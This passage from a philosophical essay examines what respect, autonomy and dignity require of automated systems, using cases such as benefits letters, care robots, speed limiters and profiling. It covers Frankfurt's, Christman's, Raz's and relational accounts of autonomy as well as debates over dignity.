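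A machine can perform its function well and still harm people, so Laitinen and Sahlgren derive norms from the people it affects as well as from its function. They ask what duties a moral agent would have towards those people in the same situation, and require the machine to function as if it had those duties. A clerk who writes to claimants has a duty not to deceive them, so software that writes to claimants ought to be such that it does not deceive them. These norms limit how a machine may pursue its main aim, whatever that aim is. They do not match human duties exactly, because a person need not sacrifice herself for others, while a machine presumably has no right to preserve itself.

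Their paper also distinguishes five dimensions of autonomy and lists such pairs for several forms of disrespect. For example, a person should not interfere with someone else's decision about what is best for them, and a system ought to be such that it does not interfere either. A person should not deny that someone can govern their own life, and a system should not "send a message" that they cannot. Weightier considerations can override any of these norms.

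A system that meets the norms shows at most quasi-respect, meaning that it functions as a respectful agent would but without recognising anybody. The duties that correspond to these norms belong to people. For example, clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and salespeople should warn customers about unreliable ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren divide the duties for AI systems among engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators. If a machine became a moral agent, it would have duties of its own, so their account does not depend on how the debate about reasons is resolved.

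An ought-to-be norm does more than restate the designers' duties, because a system can be unacceptable even when nobody has done anything wrong. For instance, a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed might stop a thousand people's payments. People can use the norm to identify what needs repair before they have worked out who, if anyone, is to blame.

The "as if" step is weaker. A clerk who hears that a claimant's child is in hospital can waive a deadline, but a system that relies on a form with no space for that information cannot do so for that reason. One could lower the norm to what the machine can do, or conclude that the machine should not handle such claims alone. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare agents with machines of "sufficiently similar" abilities, which leaves both options open. The second is better, because a claimant's standing does not depend on what the form can record.

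### A ticket machine, a letter and an apology

Suppose a station's ticket machine takes a passenger's last ten euros and jams. The machine has not disrespected anyone, as Semler and Véliz would agree. It has malfunctioned, and if the railway refunds the money promptly, there may be no disrespect at all. Now suppose the machine works, but its screen is too high for a passenger in a wheelchair. It does everything its designers intended, but the screen should still be lower, because a clerk at a ticket window would have had a duty to serve her. If the railway knows about the screen and does not fix it, the railway disrespects her.

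In the second case, a housing office's software rejects an application because the applicant's income is €40 over the limit, and prints a refusal that begins "After careful consideration", though no human has read it. Some scholars argue that decisions based on group data turn people into objects. Laitinen and Sahlgren disagree, because they think a decision can generalise and still treat people as individuals if the information captures the morally relevant facts in enough detail. A simple income limit may meet that condition. The officials who set it could give applicants' standing due weight in advance by choosing a fair limit and allowing appeals, and many applicants would prefer a quick answer to one that a person has reviewed.

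The case is different if the applicant was over the limit only because a relative had sent her money for a funeral, and the form had no place to mention it. Then nobody has considered a reason that plainly matters. "After careful consideration" is misleading in both versions, and the office can fix that by deleting the phrase.

A language-model agent reading the whole application would probably detect the mention of the funeral. This would help the applicant only if the office let the agent act on that information, perhaps by passing the case to an official. If the agent had to refuse everyone over the limit, the applicant would get a more sympathetic letter but still be refused.

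A care robot arrives twenty minutes late to help a resident to the toilet and plays a recording that says "I'm so sorry, that must have been upsetting". A person who apologises acknowledges a wrong and commits to doing better, but on Keshet's account the robot's words commit it to nothing. Semler imagines a far more capable agent, one that lacks consciousness but could explain why it had acted wrongly and offer to make amends, and doubts that its lack of feeling would excuse it from responsibility.

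The resident may still benefit from hearing that the delay was not her fault. But the recording also suggests sympathy that the robot does not have. A plainer message, that the robot was late and has alerted the staff, would come closer to quasi-respect, provided it had in fact alerted them. The apology should come from the care home, which decided how many robots and carers to have on duty. If the recording replaces that apology, the resident hears nothing from the people responsible for the delay.

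Some decisions might still need people even if automated systems improve. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that even a genuine moral agent could be unsuited to some decisions if it lacked consciousness. Such an agent would feel no emotions and could not be wronged, which matters when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility.

### Whom a requirement addresses

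A contract clause that says "the system shall respect applicants" isn't addressed to anyone who can obey it. Laitinen and Sahlgren's account suggests dividing the clause into two parts. The first describes how the process ought to be, in terms an inspector can check. For example, the housing office could require every refusal to name the fact that decided it and to give the applicant time to dispute that fact before the refusal takes effect. The second assigns duties to people: the developer must make the software record the deciding fact, the operator must report any letter that omits it, and the deployer must stop sending refusals until someone has fixed the fault. The office can write and enforce both parts without first deciding whether its software understands reasons.

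When so many people share duties, each can blame another, and the applicant may not be able to tell who failed. A requirement should therefore name one party who is accountable to the decision subject, whoever was at fault. The deployer is the obvious choice because it chose the system and can switch it off, and it can pursue its contractor separately. The deployer would remain accountable even if the agent were more capable, just as a manager who hires a competent clerk still answers for the office.

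To take responsibility for a breach, the deployer has to correct the decision and then find everyone else the same fault affected. The department that ran Robodebt failed to do this.

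## What human autonomy asks of an automated system

A deployer that accepts a duty to respect people's autonomy has to know what the duty covers. We can tell without a theory of autonomy that the benefits agency failed the woman from the bakery, but other cases are less clear. A shopping app may sell people things they want at the time and regret later, and a car may stop its owner from speeding. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems reduce anyone's autonomy, and designers who follow different accounts of autonomy will sometimes build different systems.

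Most accounts of autonomy share two sets of conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), people who govern themselves need competence, which includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Their desires and values must also be authentic, meaning in some sense their own. The entry distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which makes it wrong for others to run their lives for them, from an ideal that few people, if any, reach. Automated processes have to respect basic autonomy. Since most people are impulsive or badly informed, an agency cannot use those traits in a claimant as an excuse for failing to do so.

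### Desires about desires

The most influential account of authenticity comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, as when a smoker wishes her craving would go away. If she wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act, she has a second-order volition. On Frankfurt's account, a person acts autonomously when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and wholeheartedly identifies with it. An addict who gives in to a craving she hates therefore does not act autonomously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that, on this account, an addict who has no objection to her addiction does act autonomously, even if she could not have resisted.

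Second-order desires can come from the same bad sources as first-order ones. And if a craving needs approval from a higher desire, that desire seems to need approval from a higher one still, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment stops the series. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he thought it enough that a person feels no restlessness or resistance towards her motives. Gerald Dworkin instead required that a person's reflection on her desires be free of manipulation by others. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's approach structural and Dworkin's procedural.

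A recommender system that learns only from clicks has no access to second-order desires. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of a gaming addict who is trying to stop and keeps getting recommendations for new games. On Frankfurt's account, the service works against the addict's autonomy, however often the addict clicks. A partial remedy is a setting that lets users rule out what they don't want to want and that overrides their clicks. Dworkin's condition would also forbid the company from tricking users out of using that setting.

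### How a desire came about

For John Christman, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on it and on how she came to have it, provided nothing distorts the reflection. Someone whose upbringing left her unable to question her beliefs may be content with them and so pass Frankfurt's test, but Christman would not count those beliefs as her own.

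Suppose that after three years of using a news app, a man thinks his neighbourhood is dangerous and does not want to be less afraid. Christman would ask how he would feel about the fear if he learned that the app had shown him crime stories because they kept him reading. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, concludes from this account that watching what users do cannot show whether a system manipulates them. Developers have to ask users whether they endorse their decisions after they have had a chance to reflect.

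Respecting people's autonomy requires the developer to record why the system showed them what it did, and to explain this to them. If they are then asked whether they endorse a fear the system prompted, their answers will still be uncertain, because a researcher has to decide how much to tell them, and a person may disown the fear simply because he resents the company.

### Enough options

In a 1986 book on freedom, Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also needs an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and will never get out. The man has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but none of these choices shapes his life.

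By this standard, a system with only three settings can pass where one with a hundred fails. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that the range of options need only be sufficient, because past a certain point more options do not make a person more autonomous. They also ask whether people who want to live without digital technology have a genuine chance to do so. Anyone who needs money from an agency that accepts claims only online does not have that chance.

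Engineers can't ensure that people have adequate options by testing a single product. A tenant rejected by one landlord's screening software can try other landlords, but if every landlord in the city buys the same software, the same score shuts her out everywhere, even though the program hasn't changed. Protecting those options requires examining the market as well as the model, which an individual deployer has little reason to do.

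### Other people

Early feminist critics objected that the ideal of autonomy seemed to require people, and women in particular, to give up relationships they valued. Later feminist philosophers tried to rescue the idea, and their accounts are known as "relational autonomy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's 2000 collection is the usual reference for the approach. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes causally relational accounts, on which social surroundings help people develop and exercise autonomy, from constitutively relational accounts, on which those surroundings, or a person's standing in them, are part of autonomy itself.

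A care robot that takes over a carer's visits may keep a resident clean, fed and on schedule. On a causal account, the home should ask whether she has lost the conversations that kept up her confidence in making decisions. On a constitutive account, she is already less autonomous if the staff treat her as someone who cannot decide, even if all her abilities are intact. Technology can also support autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs "scaffolding", which includes buildings and devices as well as people.

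On constitutive accounts, people whom others look down on are less autonomous for that reason, so they also seem to have less protection against officials who want to decide for them. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid this problem by grounding the right to respect in people's capacities and potential, including potential that others have held back, which makes their account the safer one for a public office to rely on.

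### Independence, satisfaction and the feeling of control

Designers can easily mistake independence for autonomy. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, observes that everyone depends on electricity and on other people, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anybody would have it. Dependence undermines autonomy only when it is illegitimate. Pesch and colleagues report a related criticism, that technology for disabled people often helps them live as much like non-disabled people as possible, whether or not they want to. A man who needs help to dress might prefer ten minutes with an assistant to an hour alone with a machine.

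People can get what they want without governing themselves. An employer's software might assign a worker the same shifts she would have picked, but she can't change them when her plans change. People also adapt their wants to what is available, so their satisfaction may show only that they have stopped hoping for anything else. Satisfaction is an even less reliable sign of autonomy when the system itself changes what people want.

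People can feel more or less in control than they are. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, cited by Pesch and colleagues, argued in 1979 that managers win workers' consent by giving them an "illusion of choice" within tight limits. An airline passenger may feel helpless in turbulence on a trip she freely chose. Questionnaires based on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a psychological need, mostly measure the feeling of control.

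### How writers on AI combine the accounts

Prunkl's 2023 paper divides the philosophical conditions for autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and motives are not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency requires that she can act on them and has meaningful options. The threats to authenticity are manipulation, the adaptation of preferences to whatever a system offers, and deception, including false beliefs that spread because an algorithm promotes them. The threats to agency are lost opportunities, lost freedoms, paternalism, and the loss of competence that may follow when people hand over too many decisions.

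Separating authenticity from agency is useful because the remedies differ. Protecting authenticity requires regulators to decide which influences are permissible, while protecting agency requires them to decide which options are essential and who may trade them away.

Laitinen and Sahlgren's broader model has five dimensions: a person's capacities for self-determination, the duties these create for others, the respect others actually show, self-respect, and the person's use of those capacities in their life. It treats money, culture, law and information as preconditions for autonomy. Pesch and colleagues instead describe three conceptions of autonomy: agency, freedom and responsibility. Agency is the ability to make intentional decisions, a narrower meaning than Prunkl gives the word. Freedom is choosing without outside interference, and responsibility is being able to give reasons for one's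 choices.

In the benefits case, the woman from the bakery lost agency in Prunkl's sense, because she could not pay her rent or plan ahead, but not authenticity, because nobody altered what she wanted. On Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, the benefits agency also failed to respect her when it treated her as a suspect. By the Delft group's idea of responsibility, the problem was the letter, which gave her no chance to answer for the date.

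### Autonomy within a skill

The caseworker in that office can also lose autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines people who make decisions with AI support rather than the people they decide about. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. This consists of skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in the field) and authentic value formation (the ability to form values relevant to the field that are one's own). A doctor can lose either at work and remain autonomous as a parent or a voter. Some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better software with an assistant than before. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing judgement and control over their values.

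Competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. Hospital staff stop an MRI scan when they see that the patient has breathed, and pilots know by heart what to do when a warning light comes on. AI systems rarely give such signs. They are less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, but users usually cannot tell when that is happening. A tiny change to an image can also produce a badly wrong answer with a high confidence rating. A caseworker may know that a model is right 95% of the time, but she cannot tell which of today's forty files it has got wrong. She will therefore trust it too much or too little, and either way she cannot tell when her decisions serve the values she intends.

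People can also lose competence when they rely on automated systems. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on decision support, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Other research found doctors less confident in their own diagnoses and auditors less able to carry out audits. In an educational experiment, students wrote more concrete and relevant comments on each other's work with AI prompts, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers removed the prompts. This is evidence that the students depended on the prompts while learning, but the experiment was too short to show whether they had lost a skill.

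The evidence on values is more indirect. In a medical experiment, people who classified images with help from a biased AI system kept making the same kind of error after the help stopped. In another experiment, people wrote posts about social media with a language model that favoured one side, and both their posts and their later opinions leaned toward that side. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their own view, compared with 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They expect unnoticed changes to accumulate over years of use. That is plausible, but the experiments measured only short-term effects, and the medical one measured errors in classifying images rather than changes in values.

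Their proposals concern the whole working arrangement more than the model. The system should warn users when there is reason to doubt an output, for example because a case is unlike anything in the training data. They call such information a "defeater", a term from the theory of knowledge. They expect less from current techniques for explaining AI outputs, which have not helped users to tell right answers from wrong ones. One of their cases is NarxCare, American software that estimates from a patient's purchase history whether a request for opioids suggests addiction. The history can include painkillers for a pet, so a note marking veterinary prescriptions would help the doctor. But doctors who prescribe more than the software advises risk being seen as overprescribers and even losing their licences, and a warning is of little use if that risk keeps them from acting on it.

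Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of having them correct a machine. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when they worked from a language model's first draft than when they wrote the report themselves. In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately, and either could flag a case for further review. The programme found more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising. This advice becomes more important as models improve, because people find it harder to stay alert for rare errors.

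Where people and AI must share a task, as in programming, the paper suggests that people regularly practice without AI. To protect users' values, it proposes "positive friction", meaning deliberate interruptions that make users stop and think, and systems that adapt to each user's values. These two measures could conflict, because a system that always agreed with a caseworker would give her no occasion to question a prejudice against claimants. There is little direct evidence so far that warnings or friction preserve autonomy. Even if they do, a confident caseworker whose values are her own can still treat claimants badly.

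### Manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulative technology as technology that influences users covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Laitinen and Sahlgren use this definition to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons openly, and from coercion, which removes acceptable options without interfering with anyone's reasoning. A gym that refuses to let members cancel coerces them. An app that detects when a user is lonely and likely to spend more, and times its offers for those moments, manipulates her even if every offer is truthful.

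Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation undermines autonomy because it leads people towards ends they haven't chosen, or makes them act for reasons that aren't their own. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock disagree. Pesch and colleagues quote their claim that someone "can be manipulated while being fully personally autonomous".

Suppose a man has wanted for years to stop drinking. Without telling him, his health app times its messages to exploit his dread of disappointing his daughter, and he stays sober that night. The influence is hidden and works through a weakness, so it is manipulation. But he acted on the desire he wanted to act on, as Frankfurt requires, and if he would be glad to learn what the app did, he passes Christman's test too. Susser's side can reply that the app's makers decided which considerations would influence him that evening. The disagreement is partly about whether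 autonomy belongs to single decisions or to a person's lasting desires. Klenk and Hancock seem right that manipulation can leave autonomy intact, though few companies exploit weaknesses only to serve goals their users already have. The man could also complain that the company influenced him secretly when it could have asked him.

Accounts also differ on what makes an influence manipulative. According to Buijsman and colleagues, Susser's account emphasises the manipulator's intentions, while Klenk's emphasises the manipulator's carelessness. The difference matters for software that learns by trial and error, because it may exploit users' loneliness without its engineers ever having intended it. On Klenk's view, the company can still be a manipulator if it keeps whatever works without caring whether it gives users good reasons.

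### A car that will not exceed the speed limit

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish three things autonomy can mean on the road: making one's own driving decisions, being free to pursue a good life through mobility, and having a say in transport policy. They mention only in passing that a car that reads road signs and refuses to exceed the speed limit may be problematic if the driver cannot override it even in an emergency.

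The first driver objects to the limiter because she is late for work and wants to do 130 kilometres an hour where the limit is 110. She can't choose to speed, but she can still travel where she likes. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts concern her will and its history, which the limiter doesn't change, so on both she is less free but no less autonomous. If she speeds in a temper and despises herself for it, Frankfurt's account even provides a reason to support the limiter. The limiter also meets Dworkin's condition, because it works openly and doesn't manipulate her thinking.

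On Raz's account, she has a slightly better case because someone else has removed an option, but few worthwhile lives depend on driving at 130. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow Charles Taylor's contrast between restrictions on religion, which matter greatly, and red lights, which hardly violate autonomy. On a relational account, much depends on who gets the limiter. Putting one in every new car doesn't single her out, but if insurers demand it only from drivers over 75, it marks them as untrustworthy.

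The objection is much stronger if her passenger is bleeding and the hospital is twenty minutes away. The option she has lost now matters a great deal, and engineers who knew nothing about the passenger made the decision in advance. She also has a reason she could defend afterwards, which is what the Delft group means by responsibility.

Another driver paid for the limiter after two fines. For Frankfurt this is close to a model case, because she has found a mechanical way to enforce her second-order volition. When she is furious and floors the pedal, the limiter serves her autonomy by stopping her from acting on her desire to speed. Dworkin and Christman would ask how she decided. If a salesman frightened her with invented accident figures, the choice may not be her own. Raz would ask whether she could realistically have refused, since a driver who can't afford insurance without a limiter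 had little choice. On a relational account, she can be autonomous even if she bought it because her husband begged her to, so long as she trusted her own judgement in agreeing.

She may also change her mind. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that autonomous decisions stay open to revision, and they distinguish revising a decision from acting on a whim. A limiter she could switch off with a day's notice would let her revise her decision but keep her from dropping it on a whim.

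Frankfurt's account doesn't apply to the cyclist ahead, because the limiter does not affect the cyclist's desires. Christman's applies only indirectly, for instance to parents who have persuaded themselves that their children don't want to cycle to school and might reject that belief if they saw how much fast traffic had shaped it. Raz's account clearly supports the limiter, since slower cars give people who walk or cycle options they would use. A relational account also supports it, at least for an old man who needs to cross the road to see the friends who help him live on his own.

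Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that a parliament or similar body, rather than each driver, should have the final authority over how a driverless car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash, because such choices affect everyone on the road. The same reasoning applies to speed. Cyclists cannot negotiate with every motorist, and the third kind of autonomy requires that they have a say in the rules.

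None of the accounts supports a general right to speed, but several support an emergency override. If the limiter only protected drivers from themselves, Laitinen and Sahlgren's conditions for justified paternalism would apply: the harm must be substantial and preventable, the interference must be very likely to prevent it, the benefits must outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive method would work. A limiter without an override would probably fail the last condition. Protecting cyclists is not paternalism, but the limiter could still have an override that records each use, so that the driver has to explain it later.

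### Whether machine independence costs people autonomy

Giving people control over driving decisions seems to favour partial automation, in which the driver shares the work. But a blind person can travel alone only in a car that does all the driving, so for that passenger the most automated car offers the most autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa conclude that control over driving and the ability to travel alone call for different designs, and that engineers may need to look beyond their standard scale of automation levels.

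Prunkl argues that more system independence need not mean less human autonomy. Whether software manipulates a doctor or helps her notice her own bias depends on its design and use, not on how independently it runs. To illustrate the point for agency, Prunkl describes Sarah, who is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her shopping and choose what he likes. She has handed over a task but not her autonomy, because she agreed voluntarily and knew what she was agreeing to. Even if she had no time and nobody else to ask, she would only be depending on someone, as everyone does.

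Prunkl claims only that there is no inherent trade-off, and the argument shows this. The risks may still grow as systems take on more. If John does the shopping for ten years, Sarah may no longer know what food costs, and Prunkl's other paper lists this loss of competence among the threats to agency. Sarah also needs to be able to take over the shopping again.

The example fits users better than decision subjects. Prunkl notes that guidelines often call for "humans" to decide what to delegate without specifying which humans. In the benefits office, the managers chose to delegate the checking of claims to software, with full information and the power to reverse their decision, but the woman from the bakery did not delegate anything.

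## What human dignity asks of an automated system

Suppose a hospital robot washes an unconscious patient and leaves her uncovered in a corridor while visitors walk past. Most people would think the hospital had failed to respect her, and many would say it had ignored her dignity. Autonomy explains little of what went wrong, because she cannot make decisions at that moment and may never learn what happened.

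The word "dignity" has two main meanings. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes status dignity from intrinsic dignity. Status dignity depends on a person's role or conduct, so some people have more of it than others, and anyone can gain or lose it. It originally belonged to aristocrats who behaved as their rank required, but people also attribute it to those who have good manners or act virtuously. *Dignity* (Stahl, 2023) gives Nelson Mandela's fortitude in prison as an example of virtue, and two poor women in a Dostoevsky novel who wear their tattered gloves with composure as an example of manners.

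The Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to intrinsic dignity, the equal worth that nobody can lose, and the German constitution calls it inviolable. When the benefits agency treated the woman from the bakery as a suspect, she may have lost status dignity in the eyes of her landlord and her brother. Her intrinsic dignity was unchanged, but she could complain that the agency had ignored it.

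### Kantian and religious grounds

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant based dignity on rational nature and on moral autonomy, the capacity to give moral rules to oneself, which is narrower than personal autonomy. He concluded that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means can be harmless, as when a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home but also treats the driver as someone with purposes of his own.

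In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen notes the objection that basing dignity on rational capacity seems to exclude children and people with severe mental disabilities. It would also exclude the patient in the corridor. A Kantian can reply that worth belongs to human beings as a kind, not only to those who are currently reasoning, but then the patient's protection no longer depends on her own rationality.

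On the Christian view, dignity comes from God, who created human beings in his image. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, concludes that a person's worth does not depend on skills or success and remains intact in someone who is unconscious. The note warns that people who compare human intelligence too closely with AI may start to value each other for the work they can do. It makes intrinsic dignity the key criterion for judging a technology's purpose, its methods and the view of human beings it embodies. It also rules out violating dignity for the sake of efficiency.

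Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's encyclical on the condition of workers. The choice of date suggests that he regards AI as a social question of similar importance.

Ulgen describes related ideas from other traditions: a Confucian conception of dignity based on benevolence, righteousness and integrity, an Islamic one in which God bestows dignity on pious people who fulfil their obligations, and the African idea of ubuntu, which connects dignity to a person's standing in a community. Several of these resemble status dignity more than equal worth. Rueda and colleagues therefore question whether dignity can serve as a universal category for AI ethics.

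A benefits office does not have to choose between these grounds for dignity, since a Kantian and a Catholic would object to the same humiliating letter. The choice matters more when deciding who has dignity. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, for example, argues that an AI system could have Kantian dignity if it acquired certain properties, but someone who bases dignity on being made in the image of God has no reason to agree.

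### Damaging something nobody can lose

If intrinsic dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, it is hard to see how a machine could damage it. Rueda and colleagues raise this puzzle about autonomous weapons and suggest the usual answer, that people who complain of a violation most likely mean that someone treated a person as if they had no dignity, not that the person lost it.

Under this answer, whether a violation has occurred depends on how people behave rather than on the victim's condition. An inspector can therefore find a violation even if the victim felt nothing, and need not find one whenever somebody feels insulted. A loss of status dignity, by contrast, is a real change in how others see a person or in how the person sees themselves. Rueda and colleagues think it makes more sense to say that AI affects this kind of dignity, provided the critic specifies the harm.

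Stahl describes a case that involves both kinds. In 2017 Ibrahim Diallo's access card stopped working at his office in Los Angeles. An automated system sent a series of messages that disabled his accounts and ordered security staff to remove him, and they escorted him out "like a thief", as he put it. His manager could not find out why. After three weeks the manager discovered that an employee who had since left had failed to approve an action in the system, and Diallo got his job back.

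Diallo lost standing in front of his colleagues, and reinstatement may not have restored all of it. The company also treated him as someone it owed no explanation, which would have been disrespectful even if no colleagues had been there.

### Whether the word is useless

Stahl accepts that Diallo's removal can be described as a loss of dignity but doubts that the description helps. He finds it obvious that no company should dismiss someone and treat them like a criminal because nobody can question its software. He finds the remedies obvious too: a system that staff can understand and a way for them to intervene.

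In bioethics, Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept" that ethicists could drop without losing any content. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion" and said people use it mostly to condemn whatever disturbs them. Stahl quotes a ruling from the same year in which the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as a test in discrimination cases because it had found the test confusing, hard to apply and an additional burden on people claiming equality.

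Rueda and colleagues extend the criticism to AI. They count six mentions of dignity in the European Union's AI Act, which presents it as both a value and a right but never defines it. A United Nations report links dignity to concerns including nudging, criminal sentencing, surveillance and military targeting. Rueda and colleagues argue that people sometimes use dignity as a slogan, stirring strong feelings against a technology without giving a reason. They also argue that the word often stands in for a more specific value, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and that people would argue better if they named that value.

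Macklin's critics and supporters can test whether the word "dignity" adds anything by deleting it. Stahl tries this on a study in which older people said they would like a robot to detect falls, clean and make calls. The researchers wrote that most of these tasks pointed towards "maintaining independence and dignity". The benefit is still clear without the words "and dignity".

The legal scholars Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga, who proposed dignity as the basis for governing robots, instead count the term's flexibility as a reason to adopt it, according to Rueda and colleagues. A broad term can cover harms that nobody thought to list, which is useful in a constitution. But a contractor building a claims system can't do much with a term that covers both nudging and military targeting.

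The patient in the corridor is a harder case for Macklin's test. She does not know that the hospital violated her privacy, nobody has used the information against her, and she has suffered no harm that she can feel. A critic could describe the wrong as a privacy violation without mentioning dignity, but explaining why her privacy still matters soon requires mentioning her worth as a person. The critics therefore seem right that requirements should name the specific wrong, but less clearly right that the reasons behind those requirements can leave dignity out. Stahl compromises by giving dignity priority over other values in extreme cases such as torture and slavery, but treating it as one value among equals in debates about AI.

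### Starting from the violations

One way to define dignity more specifically is to start with what people regard as violations of it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, take three kinds from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. Humiliation makes a person helpless or insignificant, or takes away their control over how they present themselves to others. Instrumentalisation treats a person as exchangeable and merely a means to an end. Rejection of one's gift makes a person superfluous by refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could contribute.

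Aizenberg and van den Hoven apply each kind to AI. An opaque or biased decision humiliates people by leaving them helpless to challenge it. Companies that collect data on a huge scale to sell advertising instrumentalise people by treating them as exchangeable data points. Automation may make whole communities of workers superfluous when employers find machines more profitable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven put dignity at the root of a hierarchy of design requirements, so these descriptions affect how systems are designed.

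This approach partly answers the charge of vagueness, because the woman from the bakery can point to the letter that left her helpless, and the agency can rewrite it. The list also covers wrongs that an account of autonomy might miss. For example, a firm could pay a redundant clerk well and leave her free to do as she likes, but still insult her by telling her that her thirty years of knowledge about its customers was of no use to anyone.

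But the definitions are too broad to work as tests. A stranded train leaves its passengers helpless without humiliating them. Most employees are exchangeable to some extent, and a town that replaces its lamplighters with electric lights does not necessarily violate their dignity. The most plausible way to distinguish these cases from real violations is to ask whether the people in charge ignored someone's standing. The list of violations therefore helps identify possible violations, but it depends on the idea of intrinsic worth and can't replace it.

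### Deciding about someone from a profile

Many critics argue that automated decisions based on statistics are an affront to dignity, however accurate they are. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the ideas behind this argument, starting with the "object formula", a principle derived from Kant's ban on treating people as mere objects for other people's goals. According to the argument, a decision-maker has to consider someone as an individual to treat them as more than an object. A statistical profile predicts a person's behaviour from data about other people in the same category, so a decision based only on the profile ignores their individuality and treats them as an object.

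Ulgen gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when students could not sit their exams and algorithms predicted their grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen considers it immoral to reduce students to "mere statistics" without applying human judgement. Suppose a girl is the best mathematician her school has ever had. If the model relies on the results of earlier pupils, it may give her a lower grade than her ability merits.

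One objection is that human decision-makers also generalise from other people. An experienced caseworker who distrusts a certain kind of claim does so with a smaller sample and no record of the method. Orwat and colleagues concede that information technology treats people as numbers even when a human makes the final decision, but reply that full automation usually leaves out any further information about the person and their situation. This is true of many automated systems, but not all. An office can add a box to its form for other circumstances, and current language models can read what people write in it.

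A second difficulty is whether considering someone as an individual rules out all use of statistics. Laitinen and Sahlgren think it need not, and the housing office's income limit at least concerned the applicant's own income. The objection to statistics is stronger when the facts concern other people. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that prohibited a lender from relying exclusively on legally protected attributes in automated credit decisions and criticised the use of statistics about other people to judge one applicant's creditworthiness.

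The object formula also only prohibits treating people as *mere* objects. If the girl's school can submit her earlier work and an examiner has to consider it, the prediction is a starting point and she is treated as more than a data point. Orwat and colleagues are right that a purely numerical judgement involves a choice between efficiency and recognition of the individual, but that does not make every such choice wrong. For example, few people would want someone to assess them individually before a music service recommended a song.

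The argument therefore does not fully support its conclusion. Using a profile violates a person's dignity only when the outcome matters and the person has no way to get relevant facts about themselves considered. Orwat and colleagues similarly suggest banning fully automated decisions when the deployer cannot explain the criteria or when the decision concerns something essential to a decent life.

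*Antiqua et nova* raises a different concern about scoring people on their past behaviour. It argues that officials should not use someone's past to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude mercy or forgiveness. A more accurate profile would not resolve this concern, because showing mercy means giving someone a chance even when a model correctly predicts that most people with their record will default again. A lender may reasonably decide that it cannot afford to do this often, but a public office that never shows mercy gives up something citizens value.

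### Weapons that choose their targets

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, make a similar argument. They hold that killing someone denies that person's dignity unless an agent who understands the value of that life has judged that there is sufficient reason to take it. Because an autonomous weapon cannot make this judgement, they argue, it treats the person it kills as an object to be cleared away, even if the person is a lawful target and the weapon makes no mistake. The Vatican note likewise states that such systems lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment", and it repeats Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

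Rueda and colleagues accept that there are many ethical reasons to oppose these weapons, but find it striking that dignity has become so prominent among them. They suggest, citing a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, that campaigners benefit from the strong emotions the word provokes. Their philosophical objection is the puzzle about inviolable worth. The "as if" answer resolves it, because an army can treat combatants as though they had no worth without destroying that worth.

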